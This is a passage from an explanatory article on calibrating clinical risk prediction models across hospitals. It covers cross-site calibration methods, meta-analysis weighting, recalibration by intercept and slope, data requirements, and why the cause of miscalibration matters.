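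*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) points out that a model can also be invariant while being wrong by the same amount at every site. If observed risk is always 10 percentage points above predicted risk, one correction fixes the model everywhere. This was rare in the paper's experiments, and models with consistent calibration across sites were usually well calibrated.

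Wald and colleagues turned the idea into three practical methods:

- Among models whose accuracy on validation data passes some minimum, choose the one with the lowest average calibration error across the training sites.
- Adjust a finished model's predictions with a single rising curve, chosen to minimise the squared error at whichever site has the largest.
- Add a penalty for calibration error at each site during training.

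They tested the second and third methods on recognising tumours in tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data. Average accuracy was 66.7% with ordinary training, 71.2% with the adjustment and 75.8% with the penalty.

These gains are promising but imprecise. Each figure is an average over four training runs, and with ordinary training the standard deviation between runs was 14.4 points, which is larger than the improvement. The networks also classified images, and the main results report accuracy at the new hospital but not calibration. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as motivation for the methods and expect the methods to fail in some cases. They report that the methods mostly preserved accuracy on the original sites, which is further evidence against an unavoidable trade-off.

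Calibration at a single site is weak evidence of calibration elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared seven calibration methods on eight medical models that combine images and text. For most of the models that read retinal photographs, the methods' ranking on familiar data was unrelated or negatively related to their ranking on outside data.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports an extreme case. Five models of chronic kidney disease, trained on 400 patients from a hospital in India, had average calibration gaps of at most 0.022 on held-out patients after the best available adjustment. On 97 patients from Boston, the gaps were 0.68 to 0.76.

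Only 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 100% would have had a gap of 0.76. Several of the models evidently came close to that. The test was very harsh, because seven of the 24 predictors were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data, where 62.5% of patients had the disease. It is weak evidence of how much a model's calibration would change between hospitals that record the same predictors.

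### Weighting towards a meta-analysis

Most developers have data from only one hospital, so they can't check calibration across several. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tries to compensate with published summary statistics. The study used data from 3,245 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, France and Austria. It analysed surgery-only patients separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five hospitals in each analysis.

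Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore to 62% in Graz. A model trained at Johns Hopkins had an average gap between predicted and observed risk of less than 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where outcomes were similarly poor, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. If the developers had tested it only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they could easily have concluded that it worked everywhere.

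The proposed remedy has four steps:

1. Train a model at one hospital and use its predictions to sort the patients into eight risk groups.
2. Take the average and standard deviation of recurrence from a meta-analysis, and assume a normal distribution to estimate what share of patients in general belongs in each group.
3. Give each training patient a weight equal to the group's estimated general share divided by its share at the training hospital.
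4. Retrain the model with these weights.

If a group contains 40% of the hospital's patients but 20% of patients in general, each patient in it gets a weight of 0.5. A more complex version also weights patients by their recorded characteristics, but it tended to do worse, probably because the meta-analysis reported those characteristics inconsistently.

Among patients who had surgery alone, models from three of the five training hospitals were better calibrated on average at the other hospitals when weighted. Among chemotherapy patients, the simpler weights improved average calibration for models from four of the five. The improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50%, and the largest came from Yokohama's chemotherapy group, which had only 70 patients. When the researchers pooled all the outside patients for each model, the weighted models were significantly better calibrated (p = 0.037).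 Weighting barely changed discrimination.

Weighting probably helped because the models are approximations, and it made them fit better in the risk groups most common elsewhere, as it did for the Swedish heart-attack patients. The researchers credit the improvement to correcting for concept shift, but the method seems poorly suited to that. Everyone in a risk group gets the same weight, so the recurrence rate within each group stays as it was at the training hospital, and a model trained with these weights can't learn that patients with the same record do better in Graz.

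The study also doesn't show how weighting affected calibration at the hospital where each model was trained, since its comparisons leave that hospital out. Calibration there probably got somewhat worse, because the weighted training data no longer match that hospital's mix of patients.

For patients who had surgery alone, the model from the hospital with the most similar recurrence rate always had the best or second-best calibration, so a hospital could use recurrence rates to choose between published models. But a hospital that knows its own recurrence rate and has its patients' records may be able to correct a model's average prediction directly.

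### When good calibration is little use

Calibration isn't enough by itself. In the same study, the model from Graz was the best calibrated of the outside models for Cleveland Clinic patients who had surgery alone, but using it to decide who should have chemotherapy had almost the same net benefit as treating everyone.

Nearly all the model's predictions for Cleveland patients lay between about 20% and 45%. Even if they had all been exactly right, a range that narrow limits the resolution to 0.016, while the outcome variance in Cleveland was about 0.25. The model could therefore have improved the Brier score by at most about 6% over giving everyone the average risk. The models from Yokohama and Rotterdam gave Johns Hopkins patients risks from about 30% to 90%, and using them to decide whom to treat was better than treating everyone or no one over a useful range of thresholds.

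Removing predictors to make a model robust narrows the range of its predictions. A developer who removes every feature that might vary between hospitals may end up with a model that is well calibrated almost everywhere but rarely changes a decision. In the lung cancer example, graph surgery avoided this by keeping the reliable part of the information from chest pain.

### Recalibration

If a model's predicted risks are wrong in a new population, or after someone has removed a predictor, developers can often correct them without changing the model itself. The usual correction is

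new log-odds = α + β × old log-odds

Intercept-only recalibration fixes β at 1 and estimates only α, which shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Slope-and-intercept recalibration, also called logistic recalibration, estimates both, so it can also correct predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. As long as β is positive, neither method changes the ranking of patients or the resolution.

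These corrections give the following Brier scores in the worked example. The last row adds a third hospital, which is like the second except that it tests a random half of its patients overnight.

| Model | Hospital | No correction | Intercept only | Slope and intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ignored, not refitted | Original | 0.202 | 0.186 | 0.185 |
| Full model | Tests everyone | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
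| Full model | Tests a random half | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.200 |

At the original hospital, recalibration recovers everything the developer lost by not refitting, but it can't recover the resolution lost by dropping the test order, so the score never gets below 0.185.

The second row is a reason to keep the artefact in the model. If the new hospital has enough data to correct two numbers, the full model does as well there as the severity-only model, and it keeps its advantage at the original hospital. Robustness matters most for hospitals that can't recalibrate a model before using it.

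Recalibration doesn't help much at the third hospital. The full model gives a severe patient a risk of 60% or 30% depending on whether staff ordered a test, which they do at random there, so it often ranks patients wrongly. Checking the average prediction would miss this problem, because the average is 33% and 31% of patients deteriorate. Re-estimating the coefficients on local data would fix it, since test orders don't predict deterioration there, but this requires more patients than recalibration does. The severity-only model scores 0.185 at this hospital without any correction.

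### How much data recalibration needs

Estimating only α takes the least data, but the estimate can still be imprecise. For a hospital with 200 patients and an average risk of 10%, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for α of about ±0.46. A corrected risk of 10% could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. With 1,000 patients, the range is about 8% to 12%.

Re-estimating only the intercept needs the least data, estimating the slope as well needs more, and re-estimating every coefficient needs the most. Van Calster and colleagues recommend starting with the intercept and refitting the whole model only when the sample is relatively large. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for checking the result with a calibration curve.

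They also describe a case in which a simple correction for prevalence would have made the predictions worse. Researchers developed a model of blocked coronary arteries at 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the condition, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. Correcting for the higher prevalence would have raised predictions that were already much too high. The calibration intercept was −1.04, which means that the predicted odds were nearly three times too large. The slope was 0.63, so the predictions were also too extreme. Correcting the intercept alone would have lowered the predictions but left them too extreme, and the researchers re-estimated the coefficients.

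Other studies also favour correcting more than the intercept. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, recalibrating both the slope and the intercept generally worked better than recalibrating the intercept alone for a model already in use at a New York health system. In *Performance of early risk assessment tools*, only two of nine models of diabetes in pregnancy had acceptable calibration as published, and six did after recalibration. The other three still overestimated some risks.

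How much a hospital should change a model trained elsewhere depends on how much local data it has. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied this with intensive-care data from many centres in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. With very little local data, it was best to use the outside model unchanged, so a hospital in that position depends entirely on how robust the model already is. With more, it was best to refit it to local patients, and with plenty, the outside data added nothing. The paper's method for making models more robust helped most at the hospitals that differed most from the training data.

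### Finding the cause before recalibrating

*Against reflexive recalibration* argues that researchers should find out why a model is miscalibrated before they adjust it. Its example is a model of cancer recurrence that was developed at Hospital A and is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If researchers at Hospital B recalibrate the model, the new version will be better for most patients elsewhere only if Hospital B's grading is more typical than Hospital A's. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the original model will soon be better even at Hospital B.

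Knowing why a model is miscalibrated can help correct it. One model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer in men having biopsies. It was developed using a screening trial in which staff recorded family history for everyone. In ordinary medical records, staff may note it only when a relative's cancer was serious, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk there. A new intercept would raise every man's predicted risk equally, so it would not correct this error. Knowing the cause also helps other clinics that record family history in the same way, without another validation study.

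The paper also questions the common advice to recalibrate for "local" patients, because nobody has defined how local they must be. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive-care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and a separate study at each is not feasible.

This objection is strongest when researchers publish a recalibrated model for others to use, and weaker when a hospital corrects predictions only for its own patients. In most of the paper's scenarios, the recalibrated model is still better at Hospital B, at least until practice changes. Investigating the cause can also take months, during which doctors would be using risk estimates they know are wrong. The paper acknowledges that recalibration is often right once someone has looked for the cause, and that even a partial explanation is useful.

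A hospital could reasonably correct the intercept immediately, as a temporary measure, while it keeps looking for the cause. In the worked example, the second hospital could correct the full model this way and get almost the best possible score. But if it later stopped testing everyone, the corrected model would greatly underestimate the risk for untested patients. Staff who knew that the model relied on test orders would know to check it when the testing policy changed.

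### How seldom studies of clinical input report calibration

Few studies measure how clinicians' changes affect calibration. Neither EAML study reports calibration in its main paper, and Feng and colleagues present AUCs and specificities as their main results.

Calibration is assessed less often than discrimination in clinical prediction models. The liver surgery study cites a review of models for the same patient group, in which discrimination was reported for nearly all models but calibration was assessed for fewer than half. Eniolade cites a review that found only 13 kidney disease models whose calibration had been checked externally.

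Filling this gap would usually not require data from new patients. Anyone who has calculated an AUC from predicted risks already has the data for a calibration curve and a Brier score, and could report both before and after the clinicians' changes.
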